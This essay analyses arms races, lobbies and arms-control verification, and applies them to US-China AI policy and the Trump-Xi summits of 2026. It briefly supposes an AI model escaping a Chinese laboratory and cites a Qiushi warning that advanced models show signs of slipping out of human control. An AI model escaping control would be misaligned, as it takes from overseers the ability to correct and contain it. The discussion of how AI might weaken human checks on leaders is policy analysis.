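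Serious statistical work on whether arms races lead to war began with Michael Wallace, who found in 1979 that disputes between states almost always became wars if an arms race came first. Paul Diehl could not reproduce Wallace's measure and objected that the two world wars, which Wallace had split into many separate cases, accounted for most of the result. In his own count in 1983, Diehl found no clear relationship. Susan Sample compared the competing measures in 1997 and found a real effect, but a much smaller one than Wallace had.

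| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's figures come from one of several analyses and use Diehl's measure of arms races. Even in that analysis, nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars.

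All three studies begin with disputes, so they miss any dispute that an arms race prevented. In a hypothetical example, 100 pairs of rivals race and have 10 disputes and 3 wars, while 100 pairs that do not race have 40 disputes and 4 wars. Disputes lead to war 30 percent of the time among the racing pairs and 10 percent among the others. Someone who looked only at disputes would conclude that racing triples the danger, although the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

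Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this problem by identifying arms races among rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races were associated with more disputes and wars, and they found no sign of deterrence. They also tried to account for the possibility that hostility causes both arming and fighting, but no statistical model can fully rule that out. Nioutsikos says the wider debate has apparently reached a stalemate.

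More recent evidence on military spending is more supportive of deterrence. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) examined 161 countries over 75 years. A 12 percent rise in spending did not make conflict more likely in the short run, and ten years later it was associated with a 2 percent lower chance of conflict, relative to the average. The long-run risk fell by 3.6 percent in democracies and rose by 0.84 percent in autocracies. But most of these conflicts were civil wars, and in the country-level data spending had no discernible effect on wars between states. The result also does not contradict the finding about rivals who arm against each other, because a government can buy more weapons without being in an arms race.

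An AI race differs from these races because most of what AI companies build has civilian uses. A government may therefore find a rival's AI program less provocative than a new fleet, unless it suspects that much of the program is military.

### Groups that gain from a threat

Countries sometimes arm far beyond what their safety requires. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder traces this to domestic groups that profit from arms or expansion. Shipbuilders, admirals and colonial traders each gain a great deal from such policies, while the cost is spread thinly across everyone else. These groups know more about foreign threats than the public does, so they can exaggerate the danger, and some come to believe their own propaganda.

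Suppose a country has 100 people, and a project gives 10 of them 5 each but costs all 100 people 1 each, for a net loss of 50. If three such groups of 10 agree to support each other's projects, each member gains 5 and pays 3. The other 70 people pay 3 each and get nothing, but none of them loses enough to organize a protest.

Snyder thinks such bargains do most harm where a handful of powerful groups share control of the state, as in Imperial Germany and in Japan before 1941. Democracy helps because the people harmed by these bargains can vote. A single dictator or a united party leadership can also resist the lobbies, since it would suffer from failure itself, but nobody can correct a dictator whose own ideas are reckless. On this account, an autocracy with strong factions may arm more recklessly than one with a secure ruler. That seems to conflict with Jessica Weeks's finding that insiders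 who can punish a leader make war less likely. What the insiders want may explain the difference, because party officials who fear losing what they have are more likely to restrain a leader than admirals who want ships.

#### The German navy

Germany began building a large battle fleet under laws of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the navy minister, argued that Britain would not risk fighting a fleet that could cripple its own. The steel industry wanted the contracts. The big landowners of eastern Germany cared little for the navy, but they wanted tariffs on imported grain, which they got in 1902. The Navy League, which the arms maker Krupp helped to fund, campaigned for more ships and eventually had about a million members, counting affiliated clubs.

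Emperor Wilhelm II was also devoted to the fleet, and under Germany's constitution Tirpitz mainly needed to keep Wilhelm's favor. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg tried to trade slower naval construction for a British promise of neutrality, but the talks failed in 1912, partly because Wilhelm and Tirpitz would not give up enough ships.

Politicians in Britain's parliamentary system also exaggerated the threat from Germany. H. H. Mulliner, the managing director of a British arms firm, had warned the government about Krupp's growing capacity. In March 1909 ministers told the House of Commons that Germany might have 17 modern battleships and battlecruisers by the spring of 1912. The opposition and much of the press demanded eight new ships at once, and the government, which had been divided between four and six, eventually ordered eight. Germany had about ten such ships in service by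 the spring of 1912.

Britain nevertheless won the race, largely because its government could raise the money. It taxed high incomes and land, and held an election when the House of Lords resisted. In Germany the Conservatives, who represented many landowners, helped defeat an inheritance tax in 1909 that would have paid for part of the fleet. By 1912, two years before the war, Germany was shifting money to its army and the naval race had eased. Military Strategy Magazine's account of German decisions in 1914 describes a fear of falling behind, but that fear was mostly about land forces. The German fleet still mattered because it had helped push Britain towards France and Russia.

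#### The missile gap

Domestic politics also played a part in the American fear of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, accused President Dwight Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union get ahead, and John F. Kennedy repeated the charge in his 1960 campaign. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had given Eisenhower reason to doubt that the Soviets were ahead, but he did not want to reveal the flights.

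Within three weeks of Kennedy's inauguration, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. Later in 1961, satellite photographs confirmed that he was right, but the US build-up continued. According to the journalist David Halberstam, McNamara chose to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles because he thought Congress would not accept fewer.

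American democracy corrected the mistaken belief within a few years but kept most of the weapons that the belief had justified. Elections had helped spread the error, because a challenger gains by accusing the president of weakness and the president may be unable to publish the evidence to rebut the charge. A president accused of losing the AI race would have the same difficulty.

### Who made the AI race?

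Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race to superintelligence is largely an American story. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors and published in Transformer, sets out the evidence. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's advice on Donald Trump's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times.

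The people who spread the arms race story often gained from it, much as Snyder's theory would predict. Palantir and Scale AI warned of Chinese military AI while winning large Pentagon contracts. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, says the framing is a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

China's main AI plan, AI+, focuses instead on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 cautiously mentions exploring paths to general AI. According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a large state AGI project would need.

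A warning can be true even if someone profits from it, as arms makers did from warnings about Hitler's rearmament. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, say they want to build AGI. They spend far less than American companies, but American export controls limit the chips they can buy, so their spending is weak evidence of what they would do without the controls. While its companies stay this close behind the American ones, China's government could decide to race later even if it has no plan to do so now, and if it had a secret project, it would not describe it in a public plan. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the race between the superpowers as already real and barely controlled.

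Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument holds up well as a claim about Chinese policy so far, but it is weaker as a forecast. He worries that the story could come true because people act on it. This could happen because hawks in one country help hawks in the other. Transformer reports that when the Trump administration published its AI plan in 2025, with a first line about a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made life harder for people in China who wanted safety rules.

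### What inspectors learn

Two governments that both want to stop arming still need to check on each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections create a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government attack. If every inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would also expose dangerous secrets, no agreement is possible, even between governments that would both honor one.

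Inspectors need fewer visits to detect a large banned program than a small one. Suppose a country has 100 suspect buildings, and inspectors visit some of them at random. If cheating would need 20 of the buildings, 13 visits give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, but if it would need only 5, the same chance requires 45 visits. A government that thinks its rival could plan a crippling attack after seeing 30 buildings can accept 13 visits but not 45.

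Iraq had reason to worry that weapons inspections would expose it to attack. In the 1990s American intelligence used the United Nations inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings.

#### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. He did not need a treaty or a vote in Congress. He had concluded that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent, and that cheap germ weapons would mainly help weaker countries. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections.

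The Soviet Union expanded its program soon afterwards. A new organization called Biopreparat made vaccines and other civilian products as cover for weapons research, and the whole program came to employ tens of thousands of people. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov lobbied for the work, persuading Soviet leaders that the new science of genetics could produce better weapons. His lobbying also brought money to a neglected field. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

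American compliance was also imperfect, as someone at the CIA kept a small stock of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. A Senate committee exposed this at a hearing in 1975, within about five years of the order and without any foreign inspector, while nobody in the Soviet Union had the power to hold such a hearing.

Regime type does not fully explain this case, because the same Soviet system kept some other agreements well. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk checked whether what came out was large enough to be a banned missile, without needing to know how it worked. The germ program meanwhile continued under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had let those inspectors in, though people dispute how much he knew about it at first. To check a germ laboratory, inspectors have to go inside and look at equipment that could also make vaccines.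 When American, British and Russian officials tried mutual visits in the 1990s, Russia kept its military laboratories closed and American drug companies worried about trade secrets.

### Treaties and elections

Closed states are hard to check, while democracies replace their leaders, and a new leader may not want the old agreement. The United States has left several in this century:

| Agreement | Joined under | Left under |
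|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Nixon | George W. Bush, 2002 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Obama | Trump, 2018 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | Reagan | Trump, 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | George H. W. Bush | Trump, 2020 |
| Paris climate agreement | Obama, then Biden | Trump, 2020 and 2026 |

Senate approval does not stop a president from leaving a treaty. Senators approved the missile defense treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and George W. Bush left it without asking them. Some withdrawals were easier to justify than others. Russia had broken the treaty on intermediate-range missiles before Trump left it, whereas international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the limits of the nuclear deal.

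Autocracies also leave agreements. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and in 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. According to research cited by Way and Weeks, democracies' commitments under the non-proliferation treaty have been more durable than those of autocracies. The American record of leaving agreements therefore partly reflects the country's own system, in which the president can end most agreements alone, rather than democracy in general.

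Openly leaving a treaty does less damage than secretly violating it. The United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which gave Russia time to respond. The West had no such warning when the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention through its Biopreparat program. But six months would be short notice in an AI race, because a country that had dispersed its researchers and sold its chips might need longer to restart.

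### Checking an AI agreement

Under an AI deal, an American president would worry that China was hiding a project, and Xi would worry that the next American president would withdraw. Better inspection would help with the first worry but not the second.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because, they argue, a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy, and verification has worked under those conditions before. But today, the same data centers can train a new model one month and run models for customers the next.

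Methods of checking differ in how much they ask of the government under inspection:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it requires from the other government |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, including heat | Large data centers and their power use | Nothing |
| Counting chips as they leave the factory | How much computing power each country could have | Cooperation from a few manufacturers and the states that host them |
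| Sealed monitoring devices in data centers | Whether chips are training a large model | Permission to install them and leave them alone |
| Visits by inspectors | What a data center is running | Continued access |
| Interviews with researchers | New algorithms and plans | Freedom for staff to speak |

Verification by satellite and chip count depends least on trust in a leader. A president or party secretary cannot easily hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. But neither method can detect an algorithm, which fits on a small drive or in a researcher's memory. As algorithms improve, a dangerous project may need fewer chips, which makes cheating harder to detect, just as 5 buildings are harder to find than 20. An agreement based on computing power would therefore have to lower its limits over time.

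Monitoring devices could show more without revealing a company's code, if China and the United States both trusted them. Building that trust will take work. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden ways to track or disable them. Nvidia said they did not. The two countries would probably have to design and test the monitoring devices together.

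An agreement that the next president might abandon should rely on measures that take a long time to undo. Under the nuclear deal, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. When Trump left the deal in 2018, Iran could not simply take the uranium back, and it stayed within the limit on its stockpile for another year. If an AI agreement only required companies to leave their chips idle, a new leader could have them running again the same day. Moving chips to sites under joint guard, or not building the largest data centers, would give the other side months to respond.

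## What Trump and Xi have chosen on AI

Since January 2025 the American and Chinese governments have made enough choices about AI to allow a rough test of what drives them. The choices may reflect the leaders' own beliefs, the political systems they govern, the balance of power between the two countries, or pressure from the companies that make AI and chips. Each explanation predicts something different:

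| Explanation | American policy | Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Changes when a new president arrives and stays fairly steady in between | Stays much the same, because Xi Jinping has ruled throughout |
| Political system | Moves with voters and elections | Takes more risks, because nobody can punish Xi for a disaster |
| Balance of power | Protects the lead, whoever is president | Tries to catch up and favors limits on the country ahead |
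| Firms | Gives large AI and chip companies what they ask for | Does the same, though the Communist Party has more control over companies |

Many choices fit several of these explanations. A president who refuses to slow AI down could believe in the race, be protecting a lead that any president would protect, or be doing the industry a favor. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations predict different choices, such as when companies ask for something the president opposes.

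### Rules and chips

On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which had required developers to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan called for agencies to repeal rules that slow AI, issue permits for data centers faster, and steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It also called for more research on controlling AI systems and for government tests of leading models for dangers to national security. Officials took some of the risks seriously but did not plan to slow AI development because of them.

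Biden also wanted to stay ahead of China, and his administration imposed the first sweeping controls on sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The aim therefore predates Trump's second term, as we would expect if it came from the balance of power. Trump mainly changed how much the government asked of American developers.

Chip policy has changed direction several times under Trump. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales, and in December Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent. Lobbying may explain the July reversal, but China had also restricted exports of rare-earth magnets that American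 factories needed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips were part of the deal to get the magnets back.

The Commerce Department tightened the rules again on November 16, 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi. Lutnick and Huang had supported selling chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Huang resigned that month over his relationship with a woman alleged to be a Chinese spy, and Lutnick and Trump faced criticism for their ties to him. The Treasury and State departments helped draft the new curbs, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent has since played down his differences with Lutnick and said everyone follows the president's instructions.

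Trump now says China should get only older chips and that he could accept selling it none, though he adds that China would then make its own. Balance-of-power reasoning cannot settle whether to sell, because selling chips helps China catch up now, while refusing gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to build an industry that does not need American suppliers.

### Trump's idea of a guardrail

Trump opposes most AI regulation, but on June 12, 2026, his Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its two most advanced models off the market. The models returned on July 1. An executive order in June had described early government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has a licensing system in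 practice. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, so the withdrawal is poor evidence of how it would treat a company with which it had good relations.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump answered with his slogan about winning AI while speaking to reporters in Ireland (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In the same post, he boasted that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing bad things and already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (Chitwood 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

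That post makes the June withdrawal easier to reconcile with Trump's dislike of regulation. He seems to object to general rules more than to government control, as long as he can decide case by case when to use it. This lets him act quickly, without waiting for Congress, but companies and foreign governments cannot know in advance what he will allow.

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that monitoring, and put a board committee in charge of the whole system. The two-page accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

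### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing meeting produced little on AI.

Before the Washington summit, Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York, mainly to discuss AI, and proposed that each country notify the other of dangerous incidents. On the morning of September 24, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was and that China did too. In his remarks at the White House, Xi then called for AI to stay under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* quotes both men and a US official who thought Xi's words reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology.

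The two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took to mean at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. China's government confirmed the channel. On Trump's preferred name for the technology, it said only that it respected the American wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

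Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A model that escapes from a Chinese laboratory would presumably count, but the laboratory's managers might hesitate to report it to Beijing, let alone to Washington. The channel would also need someone at the other end with the authority to answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from the US defense secretary.

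American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it must not drift toward global governance, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to CBS News, he put the American lead over China at a year or more, about twice the usual estimate, and said a country in the lead should not open up its technology.

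Trump's government was more cautious in private than he was in public. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent was proposing a warning system to Chinese officials in the same week that Trump said he would leave everything as it was.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that they still differed in public, with Trump warning that regulation could hold back innovation and Xi again calling for human control. But Trump also told the summit that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", according to VOA.

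The next day Trump went further, saying at the White House that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would put joint guardrails in place, though he gave no details. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate safety rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview the same day. He said both that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. A drone that chose its own targets in a small raid would violate the first statement but perhaps not the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the understanding, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. Udinmwen (2026) notes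 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

No written statement includes the understanding on AI, although the leaders put other things in writing in Shenzhen. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Either the understanding was too vague to write down or one side did not want to be held to it.

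Xi and Biden reached a narrower understanding, about nuclear launches, in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. It was also firmer, because both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. Biden had also started official talks with China on AI risks, held in Geneva in May 2024, so the dialogue Trump and Xi agreed to in Washington had a precedent.

Two American presidents who agree on very little have therefore reached similar understandings with the same Chinese leader. One reading is that an accidental war would be so bad for both countries that any pair of leaders would make such promises. Another is that the leaders gave up almost nothing by making them. The United States had already declared in 2022 that a human would always take part in decisions about nuclear use. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand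 the use of AI and drones, and the Shenzhen understanding has not visibly changed those plans.

### What Xi's caution is worth

Xi has used more cautious language about AI than Trump in each of their recent meetings. In Washington he said that the two countries should compete within bounds, in "a race of catching up with one another". In Shenzhen he asked for closer cooperation against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi faces far fewer constraints than Trump, so his caution does not fit the prediction that a leader nobody can remove will be more reckless.

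However, a leader can call for human control without committing to any limits on AI, so the call is weak evidence that he would accept them. In an invented example, there is an even chance that Xi would accept real limits on Chinese AI. Leaders who would accept limits call for human control 90 percent of the time, and leaders who would not accept them still call for it 80 percent of the time because it appeals to other countries. Xi's call for human control then raises the chance that he would accept limits from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If he instead let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers, which 30 percent of leaders who would accept limits would do and only 3 percent of the others, the chance would rise from 50 percent to 91 percent.

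Xi also stands to gain from such statements in ways that have little to do with safety. China is behind, so it would give up less than the United States under a general agreement to be careful. And "human control" can mean control by the Communist Party. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", a rule that protects the party from criticism but does little to stop an AI system from escaping human control.

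An essay in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, is better evidence of real concern. In November 2026 it warned that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Although it does not commit the government to anything, the essay may make it safer for party officials to argue for caution, because they read *Qiushi* to learn which opinions are acceptable.

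Under the AI+ plan of August 2025, Chinese officials aim to have AI agents and AI-equipped devices used in more than 70 percent of the relevant market by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks. In the same session, he called for a national effort to master AI chips and software. Beijing also objected to the American chip rules of November 2026, which were meant to slow China down. Beijing's position seems to be that AI should be safe and under control, but that China should not have to wait.

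### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's behavior on chips is some evidence against an all-out race. Its companies have ordered few H200s, the best chips they can legally buy from Nvidia. According to The Straits Times, Bessent says they are trying to build their own chip industry instead and are probably many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two would probably want every good chip it could get. China seems to be accepting slower progress now in return for independence from American suppliers later, which makes more sense if its leaders expect a long contest.

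Bessent has an interest in saying this, because it makes the sale of H200s look harmless. Chinese companies have also rented American chips abroad, which reduced their need to import them. Weak orders are therefore a poorer measure of their total demand for computing power than they seem.

Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, and Beijing uses this openness to build goodwill abroad. A state that hoped to dominate other countries with a secret system would have reason to stop developers from publishing. But publishing also helps companies that are behind, since it attracts users and outside help, and Beijing could restrict it if a Chinese company took the lead.

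The best evidence on the other side is how hard Chinese companies work to keep up. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six of them of industrial-scale *distillation*, which means training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. Chinese officials reportedly defended the practice as a standard technique. Distillation is a cheap way to catch up, but it is less useful for overtaking rivals, because that requires doing something they have not already done.

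The evidence suggests that China is competing hard across AI but has not organized a state drive to reach superintelligence first. It is, however, building the chip factories, power supply and expertise that such a drive would need. A visible American attempt to build superintelligence could persuade Xi to start a drive of his own, and the party has a large enough role in the economy to redirect companies quickly.

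### Companies and other governments

American companies have more direct control than Trump over how fast they build new models. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said no safety incident had prompted the delay. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, he called six weeks substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay may barely affect the wider race, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

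Amodei also wants Congress to require developers to assess the risks of training models and using them inside the company, as well as the risks of selling them, and to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. The government could block the training or use of a model if its abilities ran too far ahead of its safeguards. Anthropic plans to try a shorter waiting period of 14 days itself.

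Amodei also calls for tighter export controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centers. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that a larger American lead would give companies room to be careful. Trump cites the same rivalry to argue for lighter rules. Amodei's argument is reasonable, but controls on China also protect Anthropic from foreign competitors, and they give Beijing a reason to distrust the caution they are supposed to make possible.

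Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding.

The companies still point to China when they explain why they cannot slow down much. Amodei did so when he announced a precautionary slowdown in September, and Altman said the same month that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Both men worry about rivals in California at least as much as rivals in China, so an agreement with China would remove only part of the pressure.

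Governments outside the two leading countries have less influence. Also on November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always control AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham's wording is close to Xi's, so China might well sign. The United States is the obstacle because it has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Burnham's plan would give Trump's successor an agreement to join, or give Trump a way to put his promised guardrails in writing.

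### How well each explanation fits

The balance of power best explains the parts of AI policy that stayed the same from Biden to Trump. Both presidents tried to keep the American lead and restricted China's access to chips, and Xi has tried to catch up throughout. Trump's remark that a leading country should not open up its technology is almost a statement of the theory. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, told NDTV that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's basic choice to compete with China, and he would probably have said the same under Biden.

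But the balance of power does not determine what a country does with a lead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the country ahead is more willing to pause than the country behind, because it can do so without falling behind. Amodei reasons in much this way, while Trump wants to press on. Both are looking at the same American lead over China, and they differ because of their beliefs and their jobs.

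Those beliefs are the best argument that the leader matters. Biden required safety reports and Trump revoked the requirement within hours of taking office, a clear case of a leader changing policy. The effect on the pace of AI is harder to see, because companies set it under both presidents.

Trump stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them in July, and he mocked guardrails in September 2026 and promised them in November. His settled beliefs cannot explain these reversals. If we attribute them to his temperament and his steady policies to his convictions, no policy could count against the leader explanation. Changes in the people around him are more informative. Nvidia's chief executive gained access to him in 2025 and resigned in disgrace in 2026, and advisers who disagreed about China gained and lost influence. Trump seems to have unusual freedom to choose, and the people who reach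 him have unusual influence on his choices.

Pressure from firms explains some of the chip sales but little else. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Trump dismissed a slowdown that three of the industry's most powerful people had asked for. Firms also disagree about selling chips to China. Nvidia profits from the sales and Anthropic wants to block them, so a president can appear to serve the industry by siding with either company.

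The evidence on the US political system is mixed. Trump changed his tone in November, less than three weeks after his party lost ground in midterm elections in which voters from both parties showed they opposed unlimited construction of data centers. Growing technology outages had also led him to replace the White House's cyber director. A democracy should respond to public worry in this way. But Trump promised in the same press conference to keep pushing for data centers, so the elections may have affected what he says about safety more than what he does about speed. The elections could have a larger effect through Congress, where Democratic victories have made safety legislation more likely.

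Xi's cautious words are slight evidence against the prediction that an unconstrained leader takes more risks. His conduct is a weaker test of that prediction than it appears, because a personal ruler might talk carefully and still gamble in a crisis, and China has not yet had the technological lead that would make a gamble attractive. Xi has also been China's only leader during the period, so nobody can tell how much of its policy comes from him and how much from the party or from being in second place.

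Trump and Xi's relationship may affect the risk of war more than it affects the AI race. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Three friendly meetings in a year probably make it easier for them to talk in a crisis over Taiwan, even though neither has slowed his country's AI program. But Trump has about two years left in office, and his promise covers only the time when both men are in power. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working groups and military channels as an attempt to keep relations calm after the two leaders are gone. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could at least write down what they agreed in Shenzhen.

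## How advanced AI could change the checks on leaders

The attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed within three days, partly because officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Research on regimes and war assumes that leaders need other people. Party officials can restrain a ruler who needs them to run the country, and voters can restrain a president who needs their taxes and their children's military service. All of the data come from states that had no alternative to relying on people. If AI can do enough of this work, leaders could face much less restraint even if their country's constitution stays the same.

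### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Autonomous weapons, unlike soldiers, cannot refuse an order unless someone has designed them to. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each of whom decides independently and is 90 percent likely to obey. The chance that all of them obey is 12 percent. If software that always carries out orders replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to 59 percent. Real officers don't decide independently, because they watch their colleagues and tend to refuse together or not at all. Even so, automation could weaken this check on leaders well before it replaced a whole army.

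The vast majority of military AI is currently used in support roles such as medicine and logistics, which account for more than 90 percent of military jobs, according to AI Frontiers. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring its drone programs together. An internal memo dated November 30, 2026, sets a target for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, DefenseScoop reports. A single command could leave fewer officers between the president and a large number of weapons, but it would also make it easier for Congress to know whom to question.

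Civilian officials can refuse orders too. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency. Officials can also delay an order, ask for a legal opinion or tell a reporter. A president could more easily keep a planned attack on a rival's AI program secret if AI let 30 people do planning that would otherwise need 300. There would also be fewer people to notice a mistake.

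Leaders' dependence on taxpayers would probably last longest. Rulers of oil states can often ignore their citizens because the government's money comes from oil rather than taxes. If AI did most of an economy's work, a government could similarly fund itself from a few companies. That would require far more automation than any country has today.

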